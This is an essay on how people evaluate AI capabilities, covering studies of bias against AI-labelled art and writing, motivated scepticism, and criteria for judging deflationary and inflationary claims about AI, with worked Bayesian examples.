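Roman Sauer's warning to mathematicians not to "defensively narrow" their subject was about motives. Some enthusiasts go further and dismiss deflationary arguments in general as rationalisations for a conclusion people already hold. Psychologists have good evidence that reading about AI changes which human qualities people emphasise, and that people often rate a picture or story lower when they think AI made it. The evidence that fear causes either reaction is much weaker.

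### Reading about AI or about trees

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began discussing how people respond to AI progress when AlphaGo was beating the best go players. Monin noticed that people met each new advance with the same response, "that's not real intelligence, it's just mimicry and pattern matching". *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes the experiments that followed.

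Santoro and Monin classed ten human attributes, including logic, language and memory, as shared with AI, and ten others, including humour, morality and love, as distinctive to humans. A survey of 200 people supported the division. About 800 others then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In a later experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Monin called the increase a "bump", but neither Simmons nor a summary by Santoro and Monin gives its size.

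The two psychologists named this the AI effect, but it differs from the older habit of that name, in which people stop counting chess as a sign of intelligence once a machine wins. People who had just read about AI's progress did not rate the shared attributes, such as logic, as less essential than other people did, though the psychologists had expected to find the older habit too. Participants were also rating what matters in human beings, not how capable AI is, and someone can value love more highly while accepting that a machine can prove theorems.

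The result does not have to come from feeling threatened. If people read about Sweden and are then asked what is special about Norway, they will probably mention mountains more often than snow, because Sweden has plenty of snow too. Reading about AI may similarly make people think of what distinguishes them from machines.

Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT became popular, and they wonder whether people who now use such systems daily still feel threatened. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that some machines can have nearly the opposite effect. When machines displayed social and emotional abilities, people credited them with humanlike minds and then saw real people, such as employees, as less human.

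### The same work with a different label

Other researchers show people identical works and vary only what they say about who made them. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 such experiments on creative writing between March 2023 and June 2024, with about 27,000 participants. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, participants rated the writing 6.2% lower on average when they believed AI was involved. The researchers tried giving the AI a name and a backstory, and presenting the work as a collaboration with a person, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the difference.

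*The authenticity penalty*, a magazine summary of the research, gives the average effect as 0.24 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who thinks a person wrote the story has about a 57% chance of rating it higher than one who thinks AI wrote it. Without any bias, the chance would be 50%.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined dozens of studies. An AI label slightly reduced how much people liked a picture and how favourably they saw its colours. It had a moderate effect on judgments of meaning, which include creativity and skill. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive color*, reports that the bias was weaker among younger people and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij also warned that many studies presented AI as an independent artist,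 which may provoke more hostility than presenting it as artists really use it. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies of news and found a small loss of credibility when it was attributed to AI.

The label does not always have this effect. Hedrih's *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label named AI or a human expert. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* reports a health study in which an AI label made accurate posts less credible but often made false ones more credible. What people say may also differ from what they do. BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?* reports that people claimed to prefer human stories, but most spent as much time and money on a story labelled as AI-written.

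Readers can also recognise good work even when it is labelled as AI-written. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg gave people stories by human authors and by ChatGPT, with true or false labels. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, while believing that a person had written a story raised ratings by only about 3%.

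When pictures are unlabelled, people's guesses about which ones are AI-generated may help a low opinion of AI to survive. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-generated. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% still chose an AI-generated favourite. In every opinion group, at least a third of people had an AI-generated favourite that they believed a human had made. People who credit the best AI pictures to humans will attribute mostly the worse ones to AI, and will form a poor impression of it even without wanting to.

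### Threat or lost authenticity

Some researchers think the bias protects a belief in human uniqueness. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments, with 1,708 participants, in which the same artwork seemed less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labelled as made by AI. Chen and colleagues note that this effect was stronger among people who regard creativity as uniquely human. But people with that belief would expect less of an AI artist whether or not they felt threatened by one.

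Raj and his colleagues measured the feeling of threat in two of their experiments, and it did not account for the penalty. Across eight studies, perceived authenticity statistically accounted for about nine-tenths of the drop in ratings. This doesn't prove that it caused the drop, since readers who disliked a story may have called it inauthentic for that reason.

A comparison with AI models also suggests that threat is not the whole explanation. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) asked 556 people and 13 AI models to evaluate passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. The bias in favour of work labelled as human was 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among the models. Language models have no careers to protect, and Haverals suggests that they absorbed the bias from human culture during training. People may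 also learn it from their culture.

Caring about authenticity is also different from denying ability. Someone who learns that AI wrote a letter of condolence may value it less but still think it well written. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that disclosing AI involvement hurt readers' opinion of the writer most in social and personal messages. The lower ratings for creativity and skill come closer to minimising what AI can do, because the pictures were identical.

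### Demanding more evidence for bad news

If a wish to protect human uniqueness affects people's judgments, it probably works through a general habit called motivated scepticism. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated this habit in experiments in 1992. They told people that a saliva test could detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that the test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result. Daniel Gilbert describes the experiments in a passage quoted by Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

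In another experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with mostly unflattering information. They could stop whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something good, while those who disliked the student soon stopped.

Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to be accurate choose the methods of reasoning they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion choose the methods most likely to produce it. Someone who hopes that AI is weak might therefore look hard for flaws in a successful result but accept a failure after a quick glance. Someone who hopes for rapid progress might do the reverse. OpenAI staff may have done this when they mistook published answers to Erdős problems for new ones, though haste could also explain the mistake.

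Asking for more evidence can also be rational. Suppose a test passes every correct result and one in ten wrong ones. Someone who thought a result 50% likely to be correct should be about 91% sure after it passes. Someone who started at 1%, for good reasons, should be only about 9% sure and is right to ask for another test. Ditto and Lopez could rule out different starting beliefs as the explanation because they decided at random which colour meant good news. A critic of AI and an enthusiast usually differ in both their hopes and their past evidence, so an observer cannot tell which difference explains the critic's doubts.

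### Doubts that need no bias

People who have followed AI for decades have heard many promises about it. Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the champion. It is reasonable to trust the next forecast less after a mistake like that, but people can remain distrustful after the evidence no longer justifies it.

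Others judge AI by outdated systems. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* asks whether people assume that AI images are abstract, with garish colours and rigid shapes, because they saw so many early ones, and whether newer images would change that assumption. *Where does the bias begin?* cites earlier work suggesting that bad or limited experience with the technology strengthens prejudice against AI art. Even an honest impression of language models can become outdated within months. About a year after Apple's puzzle tests, for example, a newer model with some outside help was solving much larger versions of one puzzle. People who only ask a free chatbot quick questions also haven't seen what a stronger model can do with far more computing power.

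Distrust of AI companies is another reasonable ground for doubting claims that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI released many of its October results without complete Lean certificates and soon withdrew a few of the proofs. Readers who waited for specialists to examine the uncertified proofs were being sensible, whatever they felt about AI.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Companies that sell AI models gain customers and investors when people believe the models are powerful. Researchers gain funding and attention from striking results. *Position* (2024), a paper criticising unscientific claims about artificial general intelligence, argues that experts in universities and companies also face strong pressure to appear competent. Treating a system as humanlike makes its behaviour seem easier to explain and predict, so this pressure may encourage experts to see human qualities in it. The paper applies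 a general theory of anthropomorphism to AI experts and does not measure how often they exaggerate. Critics also have professional incentives, since a reputation for scepticism can sell books and newsletters.

The public is also willing to consider that chatbots have minds, as ELIZA's users were. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 people in the United States, and about two-thirds gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having conscious experiences, though that doesn't mean they were convinced it had them. Frequent users gave it a higher chance. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI systems and other things, and on average they considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. People's answers seem to depend a lot on the question, so neither survey supports the idea that the public simply overrates or underrates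 AI.

### What a motive can show

Even a proven motive would not make an argument wrong. Judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis mocked one form of it, which he called "Bulverism" after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver. As a boy, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he can skip refuting an opponent, assume the opponent is wrong, and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis insisted on showing that a person is wrong before explaining why they believe what they do.

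Answering a critic with "you're just afraid of losing your job", or a result with "you're just selling something", is Bulverism, which means explaining away a claim by its motive instead of showing that it is wrong. William James made the same objection to people who dismissed religious visions by naming a bodily cause. It also applies to many arguments that judge AI by its origins, because a model's training doesn't settle whether its answer is correct, just as a critic's fears don't settle whether the criticism is correct.

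Scientists have a norm against such arguments, which the sociologist Robert Merton described (MacCoun, 1998). People should judge scientific work by impersonal criteria and ignore the personal attributes of whoever did it. This is easy to do when the evidence is public. Anyone can run Lean's checking programs on the Riemann proof, so Anthropic's commercial interest in it has no bearing on whether it is correct.

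Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word. A company may report only its successes, and a critic may collect only silly errors. Readers who know what each stands to gain can better judge whose claims to check more closely and what might be missing. For example, OpenAI's commercial interest was a good reason to ask in August how many problems its model had failed to solve. The high failure rate behind the October results made the successes look more expensive, but it did not invalidate any of the proofs.

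## How to tell a sound deflation from a rationalisation

A critic's motives can suggest which claims to check, but readers who want to know whether the criticism is right have to examine the argument. A sound deflationary argument usually has seven features:

1. It names the ability or achievement that it denies.
2. Its humbler explanation competes with the richer one.
3. The humbler explanation is the better of the two.
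4. The critic says in advance what the system will fail at.
5. The critic holds people to the same standard.
6. The argument concerns current systems.
7. The critic gives something up when a prediction fails.

A sincere critic's argument may lack some of these features through carelessness, and a rationalisation may have some by luck. People who rationalise use a reason to protect a conclusion, and if that reason fails, they look for another. Willingness to give something up is therefore the most direct way to tell the two apart, but the other features are often easier to check.

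### Naming the target

The claim that "AI doesn't really learn" has no definite meaning until the critic explains "really". In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls words such as "real" and "genuine" honorifics. They have no fixed empirical content, so a critic can raise the standard each time a machine meets it. In one of his examples, critics of neural networks counted something as real learning only if the learner could use formal definitions to justify what it had learned, as a student does when proving a theorem. That standard would exclude the way children learn to walk and talk.

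It helps to ask critics what would convince them that a system has the ability, whether that is something it does or something researchers find inside it. De Toffoli and Duede have an answer for the Riemann proof, because they want a proof to give people insight they can share.

Critics cannot always give a complete definition, though. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and Grzankowski and colleagues ask whether this discomfort is part of what a belief is. If it is, a system without feelings has no beliefs, but if a belief is anything that guides a choice, even a chess computer has some. Researchers can work with a rough definition as long as they don't adjust it after seeing the results.

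### When a humbler explanation wins

Many deflations rest on the claim that a humble explanation of a model's behaviour makes a mental one unnecessary. Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for such an argument to succeed. The first, "Competition", is that accepting one explanation requires rejecting the other. The second, "Better Explanation", is that the humble explanation is the better of the two.

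Most slogans fail the first condition. A doctor can describe the nerve signals that made someone pull a hand off a hot stove, and it will still be true that the stove hurt. Similarly, a model may both multiply matrices and work out a sum. Assuming without argument that the first rules out the second is the redescription fallacy. A critic who thinks the two explanations compete must either accept that explaining human thought in terms of neurons debunks it too, or explain why machines are different.

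Grzankowski and colleagues give one example where the explanations plausibly do compete, a model's report of a conscious experience such as sadness. Predicting some texts takes logic, so training on them could teach a model logic. But to predict the words "I feel sad", a model only needs to learn when people write them. The training text therefore seems to explain the report completely. This makes the report poor evidence of consciousness, but it doesn't prove that the model has no experiences, and other evidence might still matter.

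Critics usually prefer the simpler of two competing explanations because it assumes less. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides the matter only when the explanations are otherwise equally good, and one is often more informative than the other. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, then Anne moves it to a box. Someone who tracks Sally's beliefs will say that she will look in the basket. A model that passes by tracking beliefs should also pass with very different stories, while one that passes by matching the wording of familiar stories should fail when the details change. "It predicts the next token" fits both outcomes. A critic who expects the model to fail is assuming superficial matching, and needs to argue for that assumption instead of describing how developers trained the model.

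### Working out what a result shows

Suppose two people disagree about how a model solved a maths problem. One thinks it retrieved a solution from its training data, and the other thinks it has a general skill. They agree to test it on new, unpublished problems. They also agree that a model relying on retrieval would solve 20% of these, because some would resemble old ones, while a model with the general skill would solve 80%.

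They start at odds of 3 to 1 for retrieval, which is a probability of 75%. Bayes' rule tells them to multiply each side of the odds by the chance that side gave to the result. After one success, the odds are

3 × 0.2 : 1 × 0.8 = 3 : 4

so the probability of retrieval has fallen to 43%. A second, independent success makes the odds 3 to 16, or about 16%. If the model then fails on a third problem, the odds return to 3 to 4, because a failure is four times as likely under retrieval.

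If the first person had instead said "it's just statistics", success and failure would each be as likely under that claim as under the rival explanation, since a skilled model would also be using statistics. Each result would multiply both sides of the odds by the same number, so the odds would stay at 3 to 1 however often the model succeeded or failed. People who say "it's just statistics" therefore cannot use a model's blunders as support.

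The calculation is only as reliable as the estimates used in it. If the supposedly fresh problems were close enough to published ones for retrieval to solve 60% of them, retrieval would still be 63% likely after two successes. Disputes about contamination are largely about how high that solve rate is. The problems must also be independent. A model that retrieved one solution will probably solve the same problem with the names changed, so a second success on such a problem adds little evidence. Both people must also choose their numbers before the test. Otherwise, a critic who sees two successes can decide that retrieval would have solved 80% of the problems, and the successes will then barely count against retrieval.

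Some deflations, such as Searle's Chinese Room, make no predictions about performance and are none the worse for it.

### The same standard for people

Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures or machines by a human-centred standard while overestimating how well people meet it. Psychologists have made this mistake with apes. In some comparisons, children sat on a familiar adult's lap during the tests, while chimpanzees faced strangers through plexiglass.

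Buckner finds the same bias in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so a child who seems to learn about a new toy from a single ten-minute encounter has had at least 6,000 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner suggests that tens of thousands of examples might be a fair count. He admits it is hard to say which features of human learning should count, so his estimate weakens the complaint but doesn't show that people and networks learn equally efficiently.

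*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to tests of grammar, although Buckner set language aside. Researchers may expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with human-like knowledge of grammar, yet ignore people's mistakes when judging what people know.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two related biases. They call one "auxiliary oversight", which means assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability when something else may have caused it. They give several examples of other causes:

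- The test may demand an extra skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that small models often did worse when asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" was better English than when the researchers simply compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences.
- The conditions may be unequal. In one study, people beat models at complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. Given a few examples, models did at least as well.
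- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model, which can refine its internal state repeatedly before answering, had to complete a sentence about glow sticks that were too big for some jars. After a few rounds it thought that the jars were too big, but after more rounds it chose the glow sticks.
- Another process may interfere. Some small networks had already learned a general method of addition but still got new sums wrong until the answers they had memorised faded.

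The other bias is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's method cannot be general if it differs from ours. Claude 3.5 Haiku does not add the way schoolchildren do, but whether it can add depends on the range of sums its method works for.

A model's defenders can abuse these points, because they can always imagine some outside cause for a failure. A dispute about analogy puzzles shows how to judge such explanations. In one puzzle, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to change "pqrs" in the same way. Melanie Mitchell recalls in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models such puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Other researchers replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which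 those models did badly. This reply is legitimate because someone can check whether a model recovers most of its accuracy when it can run a program to do the counting.

A fair comparison can also count against a model. Mitchell and her colleagues gave people and reasoning models puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this difference.

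Human errors matter when the question is whether a machine has an ability that people have. They matter less to an engineer who needs a correct calculation, because a wrong answer is no safer if people make the same mistake.

### Current systems and old results

A result describes a particular model under particular conditions. Millière and Rathkopf cite mathematical work showing that standard language models cannot solve many step-by-step problems if they must answer immediately. The same models can do more when they write out intermediate steps. A critic who cites the first finding without the second describes a way of using models that developers have largely abandoned for hard problems. Critics should therefore state the date of a result, the model tested, and whether it could use tools and reason before answering.

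A careful result about a current model remains valid even if the next model fixes the failure. Mitchell rightly complains that researchers who report failures get called "AI deniers" and hear that their results are not worth publishing because AI is improving so fast. A company choosing a model today needs to know what it gets wrong today, and researchers learn more from a failure that persists through several generations of models than from one that disappears. Old results mislead only when someone presents them as describing current models or predicting future ones.

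### What a critic gives up

People need not abandon a good idea after one failed prediction. Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos pointed out that scientists rarely do, and instead protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not following the path they had calculated with Newton's laws. They kept the laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations placed it. Some astronomers also proposed an unknown planet to explain discrepancies in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

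Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and researchers confirm at least some of them. He called a programme degenerating if its supporters only explain away each failure after it happens.

McCoy and colleagues' work on the traces of next-word training is progressive in this sense. They used the idea to predict that GPT-4 would do badly on rare ciphers and improbable sentences, and then found weaker signs of the same effects in o1, which was trained differently. By contrast, a critic might say that parrots cannot prove theorems, then that the machine proved them by brute force, and then that it only recombined known ideas. Each reply might be true, but if the critic never predicts what the machine will fail at next, they are only adjusting the argument to fit each new result.

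Lakatos thought it could be reasonable to stay with a degenerating programme if its supporters admitted its poor record, since some such programmes recover. So critics who were wrong about AI in mathematics may still doubt that it will master medicine, but they should say what they got wrong and why medicine is different. This test applies to individuals, or to groups that share a view, not to "the critics" as a whole.

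### The criteria applied to seven cases

A single phrase often covers several arguments, so some of the verdicts in this table are split.

| Case | Clear target? | Competing explanation? | Failures predicted? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cues and simple rules (Clever Hans, ELIZA, image and text classifiers) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sound. Removing or planting a cue changed the answers as predicted, and ELIZA's few rules explained all its replies. |
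| "Only brute force" (chess) | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | Sound about Deep Blue's narrowness. Unsound as a limit on all computers, and no proof that the machine did nothing like thinking. |
| "Stochastic parrots" | Rarely | Partly | Once, clearly | Mostly unsound as a guide to ability. The prediction about the bear attack failed, and Bender now calls the phrase a metaphor. |
| "It only predicts the next word" | No | No | No | Empty as a slogan. The careful version, about rare tasks and improbable answers, made predictions that held up. |
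| "A blurry copy of the web" | Yes | For particular answers | Partly | Sound for recited passages but not for fresh calculations. Chiang said what would reduce his doubts. |
| "Pattern matching, not reasoning" | Sometimes | Only if the patterns are superficial | Yes | Sound for some older models. Overstated for newer ones, which solve many of the same problems but still slip in long procedures. |
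| "Only lookup", "only counterexamples", "only known techniques" (mathematics) | Usually | Sometimes | Seldom | Right about the ten Erdős problems of 2025, wrong about counterexamples in 2026, and doubtful about techniques. |

### Testing an inflationary claim

People who make large claims for AI should meet the same standards. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an argument that machines with general intelligence already exist, based on the claim that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide.

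Judging a claim about human-level AI requires a definition of the term. Some forecasters define it by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computing, while others mean a single system that can do every economically valuable task. Current models come much closer to the first standard than to the second, so people who agree on the facts may still disagree about the claim.

Weak evidence is enough for people because human abilities tend to occur together. A machine can have one ability without the others, as Deep Blue did, so the same performance supports a narrower conclusion about a machine. The comparison with people overlooks this difference, though it sounds like a demand for equal treatment. Defenders of the claim could answer this objection by naming unfamiliar tasks in advance and predicting how well a model will do on them.

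The similar claim that neural networks recognise objects much as people do has the same weakness. Many researchers supposed it was true because the networks label photographs about as accurately as people. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues find the evidence for it remarkably weak and call for severe tests. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Measuring accuracy is not a severe test here, because a network that relied on copyright tags or blue borders might score just as well.

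Some inflationary claims include predictions with deadlines. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan, in slides for a talk called *AI as Normal Technology*, contrasts this with the projected growth of radiology. The growth shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but not how well programs read scans, since a hospital may need more radiologists even when the programs are excellent.

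### Granting the ability but not the speed

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument on this difference between ability and effect. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but expect its economic effects to take decades. Companies must first turn a new method into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must then change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

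Their argument has a clear target and competes with the view that a breakthrough in AI would quickly transform the economy. Their figures are from 2024, so anyone who repeats the argument needs newer ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that a new breakthrough should not count against their thesis, nor a disappointing model in its favour. This is reasonable because the thesis is about AI's effects, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, has little bearing on it. They would be evading the evidence only if rapid changes in the economy also left their view unchanged.

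They also say that the core of the thesis seems "almost tautological" to many readers, and no predictions follow from a tautology. But they also predicted that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like the world in 2025, and that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

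The last two predictions now look doubtful. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that they have failed or soon will. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes people who say their AI forecasters beat prediction markets by wide margins. It accepts their claims, but allows that one result might be luck. Such trading profits are evidence against the forecasting prediction but don't refute it, because they don't directly compare AI with a trained human team forecasting elections.

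Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction originally allowed the human team "simple automated tools". The later guide adds that progress in AI can improve the human side as well. But if the team may use the strongest AI available, it can copy the AI's forecasts and never do much worse, so the prediction can hardly fail. They should keep the original wording so that the prediction stays testable.

If AI does pull clearly ahead at forecasting, they should give up the idea that people are already close to the limit at such tasks. They could still be right that offices and hospitals change slowly, because that argument rests on different evidence. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly. Because their prediction covers decades, shorter-term measures such as the share of working hours spent using AI would make their view easier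 to test.

### Burden of proof and simplicity

A deflationist may object that these criteria put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because people who say that a machine understands are making the surprising claim and should have to prove it. Grzankowski and colleagues start from nearly the opposite position, that it is reasonable to credit an apparently minded system with a mind until someone gives a good reason not to. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that we could conclude that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind without ever seeing them.

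A deflationist can rightly point out that human-sounding letters from a language model are weaker evidence of a mind than the same letters from a pen-pal we have never met, because developers train the model on what people write. This justifies withholding belief, but the claim that models cannot understand and never will needs its own evidence.

In the calculation about retrieval, the burden of proof amounts to the starting odds. Someone who began at 30 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 would need only a few more successes to change their mind. Four successes would bring the probability of retrieval down to about 10%. If the evidence fits both explanations equally well, as a model's reports of its feelings may, it doesn't change the odds. The two sides can then disagree indefinitely, and what people should do depends on which mistake would be worse.

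Deflationists also object that the simpler explanation should win. This argument is strongest when a single simple explanation already covers everything and the richer one adds no predictions, as with Pfungst's explanation of Hans. But a critic who explains every new success by supposing that the training data contained something similar needs a new assumption each time, whereas one general skill might explain them all.
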